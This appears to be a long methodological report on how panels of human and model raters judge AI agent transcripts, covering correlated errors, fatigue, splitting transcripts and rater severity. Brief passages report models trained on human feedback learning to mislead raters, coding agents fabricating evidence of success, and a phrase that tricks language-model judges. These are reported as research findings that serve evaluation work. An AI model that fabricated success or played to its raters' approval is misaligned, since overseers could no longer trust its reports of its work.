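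The choice of reference label also favours the human panels. The most common human answer counts as correct, so a large enough panel of people would be right on nearly every item by definition. An item that misleads most people would not count as a human error. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how independently people would err on a long transcript with a known outcome, and they are more likely to be too high than too low.

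### Estimating what the judges have in common

Some statistical methods try to separate quality from other factors that affect several raters at once. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's quality and hidden factors, such as a shared preference for length. It uses the correlations between judges to separate direct links between particular judges from a few factors that influence many of them. It then identifies which factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly.

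Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small language models on 12 datasets. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, but on that dataset its error was only 9% lower than that of a plain average of the scores. On all six datasets with two possible answers, one version of CARE beat both majority voting and Dawid–Skene. Dawid–Skene did worse than majority voting on three of these, including one where it was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for majority voting and 77.9% for CARE.

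The method can also show what the judges have in common. In a dataset of peer reviews, one hidden factor correlated with review length at 0.49. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave the judges wrong answers containing phrases known to fool language models. With the phrase "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers, and CARE accepted none.

By default, CARE's version for numerical scores assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated items when this is a risk. CARE also needs many judges to score the same items, and an organisation with three people per transcript does not have enough overlapping ratings to estimate hidden factors. Methods of this kind cannot find an error that affects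 nobody's rating.

### Outputs that win approval

Training on human ratings can make shared errors more common. If raters approve of wrong answers because they sound convincing, the model learns to produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs. After training, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

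An increase of this size harms a panel more than a single rater if it pushes the rate at which each rater accepts wrong outputs above one half. For example, if that rate rises from 40% to 64%, the rate for a majority vote of five raters rises from 32% to 75%.

Coding agents can also mislead raters about what they have done. In *Failure as a Process*, annotators found that 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. A rater who reads mainly the ending would therefore see the false evidence and might miss the earlier mistake. The false evidence may not come from training on human ratings, but it affects a panel in the same way, because every rater who trusts the agent's last message makes the same error.

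Some errors show no visible sign until many steps later. In one run from the same study, a command at step 2 failed to move the agent into the right folder and printed nothing. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared only at step 23. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

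### Drafts written by a model

Model-written drafts save annotators time, but if all the annotators see the same draft, it becomes another shared influence on their answers. Both annotators in *Failure as a Process* saw the same draft.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled the decisive error in each failed run after seeing three models' answers. Two annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time on customer-service tasks, where runs had about 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time on coding tasks, where runs had about 120. The coding figure is well above the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*.

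The coding figure leaves out the hardest cases. Three annotators labelled 110 coding runs, and Qi and colleagues kept the 86 on which at least two agreed. No two annotators agreed on the other 24, so pairwise agreement across all 110 was about 52%. The annotators also knew which tests had failed, which would help them agree whether or not they followed the models.

To check whether the models' suggestions unduly influenced annotators, Qi and colleagues compared each model's suggestions with the final labels. The suggestions matched 53% to 77% of the labels on customer-service tasks and 31% to 56% on coding tasks. No single model determined the labels, but a suggestion could match the final label either because both were right or because the annotators accepted a plausible mistake. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a second group of annotators who work without suggestions.

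*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) made a similar comparison on short texts, with two annotators judging the emotions in 40 fragments. Hiding the model's labels lowered their agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. A study that small could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suggestions may also matter more in a long transcript, where they affect which steps an annotator reads.

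In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose likely error locations in 1,243 failed search-agent runs, which averaged 65,100 tokens. One annotator then labelled each run and could correct or discard the proposals. Because each run has only one person's label, we can't tell how often another annotator would have chosen a different step. Liang and colleagues left Opus 4.6 out of the models later tested against these labels, so no model was graded on answers it had helped write, but they did test Claude Opus 4.8, from the same family. Excluding the whole family might not have been enough either, since the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's study each combined models from different developers.

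### Raters who consult a chatbot

A crowd worker who pastes the transcript into a chatbot submits the chatbot's rating instead of their own. If several workers do this, the organisation pays several times for the same rating.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 participants on each, and flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using language models. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

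If these rates held for rating transcripts, chatbot users would form a majority on 97% of five-person panels from Mechanical Turk and 0.5% of those from Prolific. The rates for transcripts could be lower, because choosing "pass" takes less writing than answering a survey question, or higher, because a long transcript gives workers more reason to look for help. Workers may use different chatbots, but Kohli's results suggest that this would make their ratings only slightly more independent.

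### Convincing explanations of failure

Agreement on the cause of a failure may mean only that raters find the same explanation convincing. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such explanations by restoring the computer to its state after a given step of a coding agent's failed run and letting the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. If that chance falls sharply between two steps, the later step did the damage. The method took an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs.

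A software engineer and the model Claude Opus 5.5 each looked for the first mistake in 30 of the failed runs. They gave the same answer on 15, agreeing with each other more than either did with any other model in the study. But when Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chances of success just before and after the chosen steps, they found no drop at five of the ten steps tested for the engineer or at nine of the twelve tested for Claude. Four OpenAI models did no better. Only seven of their 162 answers on the 47 runs fell where the agent's chances dropped most.

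The two most similar OpenAI models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, and both reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Anyone who judged reliability by agreement would have trusted this pair most, even though the two models were nearly equivalent to a single rater.

Readers seem to notice the step where a wrong idea has visible consequences. The OpenAI models chose code edits in 31% of their answers, but only 6% of the most damaging steps were edits, and 81% were steps where the agent was reading something. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. The library agent made the same kind of error when it misread the settings file.

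These measurements don't prove that the readers were always wrong. A step can be a real mistake without lowering the agent's chances of success, if the agent would almost always have made the same mistake anyway. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined gradually, so no single step caused most of the loss. Shen and colleagues also used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a chosen step, which is too few to detect small drops reliably. But the measured drops are more useful for deciding where to restart the agent. In their calculations, restarting at points chosen from the measurements raised the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the OpenAI models had named lowered it.

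### Tests that three developers approved

The tasks in that experiment came from SWE-bench Verified, whose history shows that even a cautious panel can miss a common kind of flaw. OpenAI created this set of 500 programming tasks in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed a task if any one of them reported a serious problem with its description or tests. This any-flag rule catches more failures than any other way of combining three verdicts.

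In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The numbers alone don't show that the developers' errors were correlated. In the original review, at least one developer had reported unfair tests in 61% of tasks. If all those reports were right, three developers working independently and each noticing 57% of unfair tests would have let through about as many as the audit found. But the kind of flaw suggests a shared cause. Some tests required details of one solution that the task description never mentioned, and such a test looks reasonable to anyone who has that solution in mind. The auditors started from tasks that strong models kept failing, which gave them a clue the first reviewers lacked. Some of the failures Shen and colleagues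 studied may also have been correct solutions that a test rejected.

### Making errors less alike

Reducing the correlation between raters can help more than adding raters. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between the nine models, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their value from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5. Doubling the panel to 18 models, with the correlation still at 0.39, would raise it only to 2.4.

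Raters that seem varied can still make the same errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. For human raters, the variety that matters is in what they look for. In Russell and colleagues' study, five experienced readers relied on different clues to detect AI-written articles, so when one reader's clue stopped working, the other four could correct that reader.

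An organisation can assign such differences deliberately. One rater could look for evidence that the agent met each of the task's requirements, while another follows the agent's decisions from the beginning and a third checks the final files without reading the agent's explanation. Similarly, Liang and colleagues had a language model examine each failed run in three ways: freely, backwards from unmet requirements, and forwards through the agent's decisions. The model then compared the three reports with the transcript, and it could side with a minority if the evidence supported it. With GPT-5.5, this method located the exact step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best alternative. Some of the gain may come from the additional computation, but the rule about minorities is also useful for human raters. If one rater finds the documentation page that gives the grace period in hours,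 that rater's judgment should prevail over the judgments of four who didn't look for it.

Better guidelines can help by teaching raters to catch the same errors. In the example with 15% misleading transcripts, suppose a new instruction to check the units of every setting raises accuracy on those transcripts from 0.3 to 0.6. A panel of five would then be right 90.3% of the time instead of 82.5%, and the accuracy of larger panels would no longer be capped below 100%. Adding ten raters without the instruction would raise the panel's accuracy to only 85.4%. Someone has to discover the problem before writing the instruction, so this works best for errors that recur.

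If raters record a verdict before they see a model's draft or talk to one another, the organisation can measure how much the draft or the discussion changed their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discussion gives each person more evidence but makes their judgments more alike. Five verdicts given after a discussion therefore count as fewer independent votes than five given before it, even if each is more accurate.

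The "surprisingly popular" voting rule can sometimes find the right answer when most raters are wrong. Prelec and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than the raters predicted. Suppose 30% of raters mark the library run as a fail. They expect 20% of raters to do so, because they know the error is easy to miss, while the raters who pass the run expect 5%. The average prediction is 9.5%, which is below the actual 30%, so the rule selects "fail".

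The additional question takes little time once a rater has read the transcript. But the rule depends on good predictions. If 10% of raters wrongly fail a sound transcript and raters predicted on average that 5% would fail it, the rule rejects it. Prelec and colleagues' guarantee applies to very large groups of similar people, but a panel of five gives only a rough estimate of how popular an answer is. Ai and colleagues found that the rule had no advantage over majority voting in their mathematical model of language-model panels, which assumes independent errors. The rule is most promising for errors that a minority of raters can recognise and expect others to miss.

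## Reading time, fatigue and splitting the text

A panel can miss an error because none of its raters know what to look for, or because they all stopped reading too soon. An organisation with an hour of rater time for a transcript can use it for one long reading or several short ones. The better choice depends on how accuracy grows with reading time.

### One long reading or three short ones

Suppose a 60-minute reading gives the correct verdict 90% of the time. If three people read for 20 minutes each and err independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the accuracy of one short reading. This reaches 0.9 when p is about 0.80. Guessing at random is right half the time, so the first 20 minutes have to provide about three quarters of the full hour's improvement over guessing. If the long reading is right only 80% of the time, the short readings need an accuracy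 of about 0.71 to match it.

The table applies this to three invented kinds of transcript. Every plan uses 60 minutes of reading in total.

| | Early minutes teach most | Accuracy rises steadily | Little is clear until late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-minute reading | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| One 20-minute reading | 0.840 | 0.633 | 0.520 |
| Majority of three 20-minute readings | 0.931 | 0.695 | 0.530 |
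| One 12-minute reading | 0.750 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| Majority of five 12-minute readings | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.500 |

Short readings do better only in the left-hand column, and even there five readings are worse than three. That column might fit a research report whose main fault is invented citations, because a reader can check any citation on its own and a few checks reveal the problem. The right-hand column is closer to a coding run in which nobody can judge the final program without knowing what the earlier steps changed.

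In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) measured part of this start-up time. Their raters checked summaries of short stories, one clause or phrase at a time, against originals of about 5,000 words. The median time per judgment was 116 seconds for the first five parts of a summary and 41 seconds over all parts. Krishna and colleagues attribute the difference to raters getting to know the story. One rater began by skimming, then decided it was easier to read the whole story first.

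Showing raters where to look saved less time than one might expect. When Krishna and colleagues highlighted the relevant sentences by hand, the median time for the first five parts fell to 60 seconds, but the overall median stayed at about 40 seconds. Accuracy was 92%, against 93% without highlights. Three separate readers would each have to get to know the material, so three short readings leave less time for useful judging than one long reading of the same total length.

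The errors of hurried readers are also unlikely to be independent. If three people each read the first 20 minutes of an hour-long transcript, all three miss whatever comes later, and voting does not correct for this. If they read different thirds instead, a majority vote would not work, because only one of them would see any given step. The organisation would have to reject the transcript if any reader found a serious error, which amounts to splitting the text.

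A pilot study can show which column applies. Raters read transcripts with known answers and record a provisional verdict after 20, 40 and 60 minutes, so each reading gives three points on the curve. With 100 readings, an accuracy near 0.8 at 20 minutes has a standard error of four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7. Giving an early verdict may make raters reluctant to change their minds, so a few should give only a final verdict for comparison.

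### Tired raters and practised raters

Accuracy also depends on how much a rater has already read that day or that month. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that sets chance agreement by the number of labels, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

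The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in training to 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. If tweets arrived at random in the proportions of the final labels (42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive), runs would average about 1.6. The later runs are longer than that, but a batch with more tweets of one kind would also lengthen them.

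Faster labelling did not explain the fall in agreement. The students' median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement was also no lower on tweets that the students labelled quickly.

Agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and apply the same standard to borderline cases.

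The students may also have agreed early on because they were sitting together and talking. At nine to twenty seconds per tweet, three people who finish within a minute of each other are only a few tweets apart in the same list. If they did talk, the early agreement was too high, and the later fall overstates how much their work got worse. The study had no reference labels, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell at all.

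Other researchers have found that raters improve as they work. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite studies in which labels grew more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per item dropped quickly and then levelled off. To avoid the effects of fatigue, they left the last items labelled by the most prolific raters out of their own analysis.

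Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested the effect of practice using longer material. They asked 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, to identify 20 techniques of social influence in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and agreement hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, went from 0.319 to 0.327, and the difference was not statistically significant. Alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and stayed at about 0.29 among the other raters. The raters became more confident but found the work more demanding, with average workload rising from 51 to 61 on a 100-point scale.

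Markiewicz and colleagues also compared the two sets of labels as training data. They gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured its overlap with the labels of the main set, which was 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. They take this as a sign that the later labels are better. But they had held a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first 30 dialogues, so the later labels and the main set both came from people who had attended it. The later labels could match the main set better because the raters had settled into the same habits, correct or not.

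These findings are compatible if practice helps early and fatigue sets in later, but the studies measured different things over different periods. None of them had people read agent transcripts for a full working day. At 25 minutes per transcript, a rater may read too few in a shift to improve with practice, but still get tired.

### When everyone tires at the same point

Fatigue reduces a panel's accuracy less if raters tire on different transcripts. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time in the first third of a shift, 75% in the second and 65% in the last. If they all read the transcripts in the same order, every transcript in the last third gets only tired raters. With a separate random order for each rater, a transcript will usually get a mix of tired and fresh raters.

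| | Same order for everyone | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, all transcripts | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Majority of three, last third of the shared list | 71.8% | 84.4% |
| Majority of nine, all transcripts | 92.5% | 95.1% |

For a panel of three, shuffling barely changes overall accuracy, but it stops errors from concentrating in the same transcripts. The organiser can also rotate the list so that one person reads each transcript early in the shift, another in the middle and another late. This raises overall accuracy slightly, to 84.9%.

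Shuffling helps comparisons between systems much more. Suppose two agents each fail on 20% of tasks, and raters notice 70% of failures in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, with no false alarms. If everyone reads agent A's runs in the morning and agent B's in the afternoon, A appears to fail on 14% of tasks and B on 8%. A majority vote of three raters widens the gap, to 15.7% and 7.0%. If each rater reads the runs in a shuffled order, a single rater flags about 11% of each agent's runs.

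*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a shift of this kind in an experiment with 917 crowd workers. Each worker was randomly assigned one of five task designs and judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One group judged every tweet for hate speech, then went through the same tweets again for offensive language. Another group did the reverse.

| | Asked in the first pass | Asked in the second pass |
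|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled offensive | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Tweets labelled hate speech | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Workers used each label less often when it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible cause. Alternatively, people who have already marked a tweet as hate speech may see less reason to mark it as offensive too. Either way, the order moved the whole group's labels in the same direction.

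This conflicts with one way of raising agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters complete each batch within a set period, because their students agreed more when they worked at the same time. The advice is sound if raters agree more because they are all fresh, but if they agree because they are all in the same mood or equally tired, their errors become more alike and the vote is less useful. A schedule can keep the benefit by giving all raters the same week but a different order of items within it.

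### Checking for drift

Repeating items without telling the raters shows how consistent each person is. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each worked in a separate random order, without knowing whether a sentence dated from 2019 or 2026, and saw 80 early items again later, mixed in with new ones. One gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. The two agreed with each other on 74% of items, so one of them matched their own labels from a few hundred items earlier only slightly more often than they matched their colleague's.

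The direction of the changes distinguishes random inconsistency from drift. The less consistent researcher switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other researcher switched to it twice and never away from it, but two changes are too few to tell whether this was drift.

That second researcher's overall rate did change between batches. On sentences from 2026 papers, it rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the researcher labelled on a different day, but it was flat within each batch. The researcher may have applied a different standard on the second day. The second batch also contained a larger share of 2026 sentences, and Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how common a category is can change how readily people apply it. Because both batches mixed old and new sentences, neither explanation can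 account for the difference between 2019 and 2026. If the researcher had labelled all the 2019 sentences on one day and all the 2026 ones on another, the change in rate would have been a serious problem.

Hidden repeats cannot reveal an error that a rater makes every time. A rater who never checks units will pass the library agent's run both times and appear perfectly consistent. Raters of long transcripts may also recognise a repeat and remember their verdict. Long repeats also take a lot of time. Eighty of them at 25 minutes each take 33 hours, and give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points for a self-agreement of 80%. One rater's eight repeats give a standard error of 14 points, so an organisation would have to pool the repeats of about ten people to reach eighty. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, gave each of six physicians only six repeats of short medical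 answers and could draw no conclusion from them.

Planting transcripts that the organisation already knows are failures tests attention more directly. This is most useful when failures are rare. If 5% of transcripts are failures, 36% of raters who read 20 transcripts will see none, so an unbroken run of passes from them doesn't show whether they are reading closely. Planting failures both early and late in each shift shows whether raters miss more of them as they tire. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share they catch takes about 40 planted failures in each position across the whole group. Planting too many may change the raters' standards, because they will come to expect failures.

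Long runs of the same verdict are easy to monitor, but they aren't evidence of carelessness by themselves. If 5% of transcripts are failures, even a perfect rater will pass an average of 19 in a row between failures. A long run is still a reason to give the rater a transcript with a known failure next.

If raters miss failures late in a shift, shifts should be shorter. They should end between transcripts, because a rater who stops halfway through one has to reread the beginning the next day. Shuffling the order of transcripts spreads the errors of tired raters across them but doesn't reduce fatigue.

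### Judging an output in small units

Splitting an output into units gives each rater less to keep in mind. Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. In the first method, three people each scored the whole summary for faithfulness to the original. In the second, three people judged whether each clause or phrase was faithful, and the summary's score was the share judged faithful.

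Judging by unit reduced the standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical articles. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, but judging by unit gave narrower margins of error.

Part of this improvement comes from averaging over units. If a summary has 20 units and each rater has a 10% chance of misjudging each one, the raters' scores have a standard deviation of only 6.7 points, because most of the mistakes cancel out. The small spread makes the average more stable, but it doesn't show that raters judged each unit well.

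Raters can skip some units when the goal is an average. When Krishna and colleagues used only half of the judgments, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the full ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. They warn that sampling may work less well when errors are few. If one unit in 20 is wrong, a person who reads a random half misses it half the time, so sampling is a poor way to decide whether a particular transcript failed.

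Each unit has to be small enough to contain only one claim. Krishna and colleagues split sentences into clauses because many sentences contained several claims. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, describes how two people who look at different parts of a long sentence give it different labels, though both can be right about the part they looked at.

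*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to answers that a model bases on supplied documents. Its 18 trained annotators marked sentences as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, not mentioned in them, or supplementary. The documents averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. In the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and a final two did so if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, Chen and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to remove the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sentence.

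After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If annotators erred independently and chose between only two labels, two who agreed would have been right 92% of the time. With four labels, the figure would have been higher still, because two annotators who were both wrong would sometimes have chosen different labels. Annotators evidently made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, even though each unit was short.

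Under the same two-label assumption, adding people only after a disagreement is a good use of money. It takes an average of 2.96 labels per sentence and is 90% accurate, compared with 87% for a fixed panel of three. But nobody rechecks a sentence if the first two people make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues then gave the whole answer the strictest label of any of its sentences, so one unsupported sentence made the answer unfaithful. This rule makes sense when a single false statement does harm, but it increases false alarms. Suppose raters wrongly reject 2% of sound units. With one rater per unit, an entirely sound output fails 33% of the time if it has 20 units and 70% of the time if it has 60. Taking the majority of three independent raters on each unit lowers these rates to 2.3% and 6.9%. When one bad unit can decide the verdict, having several ratings per unit therefore matters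 more for longer outputs.

### What the parts do not show

Some qualities belong to an answer as a whole rather than to any one sentence. Bologna and colleagues asked the six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences separately, with the full answer in view. The table gives their agreement, measured with the same version of kappa that Abdulmumin and colleagues used. The two figures for sentences come from two ways of combining the ratings.

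| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can check a claim about a dose without the rest of the answer, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on what the others say, and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. The physicians reported that single sentences were harder to judge when context mattered. If few sentences were wrong, their high agreement on correctness is weak evidence that they identified the same sentences as wrong.

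Sentence ratings also took longer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar scores for about half the effort, so someone who wants an average can avoid the extra time.

In an agent transcript, a failure can consist of two steps that each look fine. Suppose the library also requires that children never pay late fees. At step 12, the agent writes an exemption for them. At step 44, while shortening the code, it replaces the function with one that has no exemption. None of the twelve tests involves a child, so they still pass. If six people each judge ten steps, the person with steps 11 to 20 sees a correct exemption, and the person with steps 41 to 50 sees a tidy function. Both approve what they read, and adding more raters with the same excerpts would not expose the failure.

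The loss from splitting can outweigh the gain. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which 60 are visible within one excerpt and 40 appear only when someone compares distant steps. Raters who see only excerpts and catch 90% of the visible failures find 54, and even perfect raters would find only 60. One person who reads everything and catches 65% of each kind finds 65.

Overlapping the excerpts helps only if the overlap is longer than the distance between the two steps. Here that distance is 32 steps in a run of 60, so the raters would have to read most of the transcript twice. Distances in real runs can be longer. In *LongRCA Bench*, a rater who saw only the last 40 steps would have missed the decisive error in more than half of the runs.

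Showing every rater the task instructions takes less time. If the instructions take five minutes to read and the transcript takes 60, six people with ten minutes of transcript each need 90 minutes in total, compared with 65 for one person. The rater of steps 41 to 50 would then know that children are exempt and could notice that the exemption was missing. This works for requirements stated in the instructions, but not when the agent made a decision earlier in the transcript, such as storing dates in a particular format, and later did not follow it. Each rater can instead give the next a list of the agent's decisions, although an omission from the list will mislead everyone who relies on it.

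Raters can also divide the work by question instead of by position. One person can check the rule about children across the whole run by searching for keywords instead of reading every line. Four of the five raters whom Krishna and colleagues questioned already searched for keywords. In the library run, a search for "child" finds the exemption at step 12 but nothing in the function at step 44, and that omission is the failure. Raters cannot search for a requirement that nobody thought to list, so at least one person still has to read the run from beginning to end.

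## Raters with different standards

Two people can notice the same faults in a transcript and score it differently because one is stricter. Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower or higher than others do. On a pass-or-fail question, a strict rater catches more failures but also rejects more sound outputs, and a confusion matrix captures both effects. On a scale, severity shifts all of a rater's scores, so a system can look worse than it is because strict people happened to rate it.

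### Severity in an average score

A rater's score for an output is the sum of four parts:

score = output quality − rater severity + interaction + noise

The interaction is how one rater reacts to one output, such as disliking its layout. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored that output again. Separating the two requires the same rater to score the same output more than once, so most analyses combine them.

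Suppose k raters divide the work on n outputs from one system equally, and each output gets m ratings. If the parts vary independently, the system's average score has variance

σ²(quality)/n + σ²(severity)/k + σ²(interaction and noise)/(nm)

Each output has its own quality, and each of the nm ratings has its own interaction and noise, so the errors from these sources average out as n grows. Severity takes only k values, one per rater, so its error does not average out when the same k people rate more outputs.

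The table gives the standard error of a system's average on a five-point scale. It assumes three ratings per output and standard deviations of 0.8 for quality, 0.4 for severity and 0.6 for interaction and noise together.

| Outputs rated | 3 raters in total | 10 raters in total | 30 raters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

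With three raters, going from 50 outputs to 1,000 barely reduces the standard error and, at 25 minutes per rating, adds almost 1,200 hours of rating time. Dividing the original 150 ratings among 30 people nearly halves the standard error and adds no rating time, although the organisation has to recruit and train more people.

### Comparing two systems

If the same people rate both systems, each person's severity lowers both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. With 200 outputs per system and three raters who score everything, the standard error of the difference is 0.09 points. If a different panel of three rates each system, the standard error is 0.34 points, and two equally good systems will appear to differ by more than half a point 14% of the time.

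Differences in raters' strictness cancel out when comparing two agents only if each rater provides the same share of the ratings for both. Suppose a strict rater scores everything one point lower than a lenient one. If the strict rater provides 80% of agent A's ratings and 20% of agent B's, and the lenient rater provides the rest, B will appear 0.6 points better than an equally good A.

Raters can also differ in which system's style they like. These differences don't cancel when the same raters score both systems, and rating more outputs doesn't reduce their effect. If each rater's liking for each system varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true standard error with three shared raters is 0.19 instead of 0.09. A standard test based only on variation between outputs would still use 0.09, and would give a significant result for equally good systems 36% of the time, rather than the intended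 5%.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found a similar rate in simulations based on real ratings. They had 60 crowd workers judge summaries and estimated how much the workers differed in strictness and in their preferences between systems. They then simulated ratings of equally good systems by raters who differed to the same degree. When three people judged the summaries of all 100 documents, standard tests falsely detected a difference between systems in about 40% of trials. With 60 people, the rate was still about three percentage points too high.

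Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between raters as well as differences between systems. Readers of published evaluations often can't judge how serious the problem is, because 58 of the 95 studies Steen and Markert surveyed did not give the total number of raters.

### Five raters and five systems

Differences in taste can matter more than differences in strictness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) asked five AI systems ten questions about each of 21 annual filings by large technology companies. Five people scored the 1,050 answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Mohsin calls them experts, but they had backgrounds in engineering and language processing, not financial analysis.

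The raters agreed little more often than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between −0.07 and 0.125 across systems and criteria. The next table shows each rater's average published score over the five criteria.

| Rater | GPT-4 | Gemini | Perplexity | Claude | DeepSeek | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.84 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 4.10 | 4.08 | 3.99 | 3.86 | 4.03 |
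| 3 | 4.11 | 4.17 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Average | 4.08 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.99 | 3.92 | 4.00 |

Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement, because the strictest and most lenient raters are only 0.15 points apart on average. But the raters rank the models differently, with rater 3 putting Gemini first and rater 5 putting it last. GPT-4 leads Gemini by 0.07 on average. If the five raters are a sample of possible raters, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from −0.10 to 0.24, so another five people could easily reverse it. GPT-4's lead over DeepSeek is more reliable, since all five raters put GPT-4 ahead.

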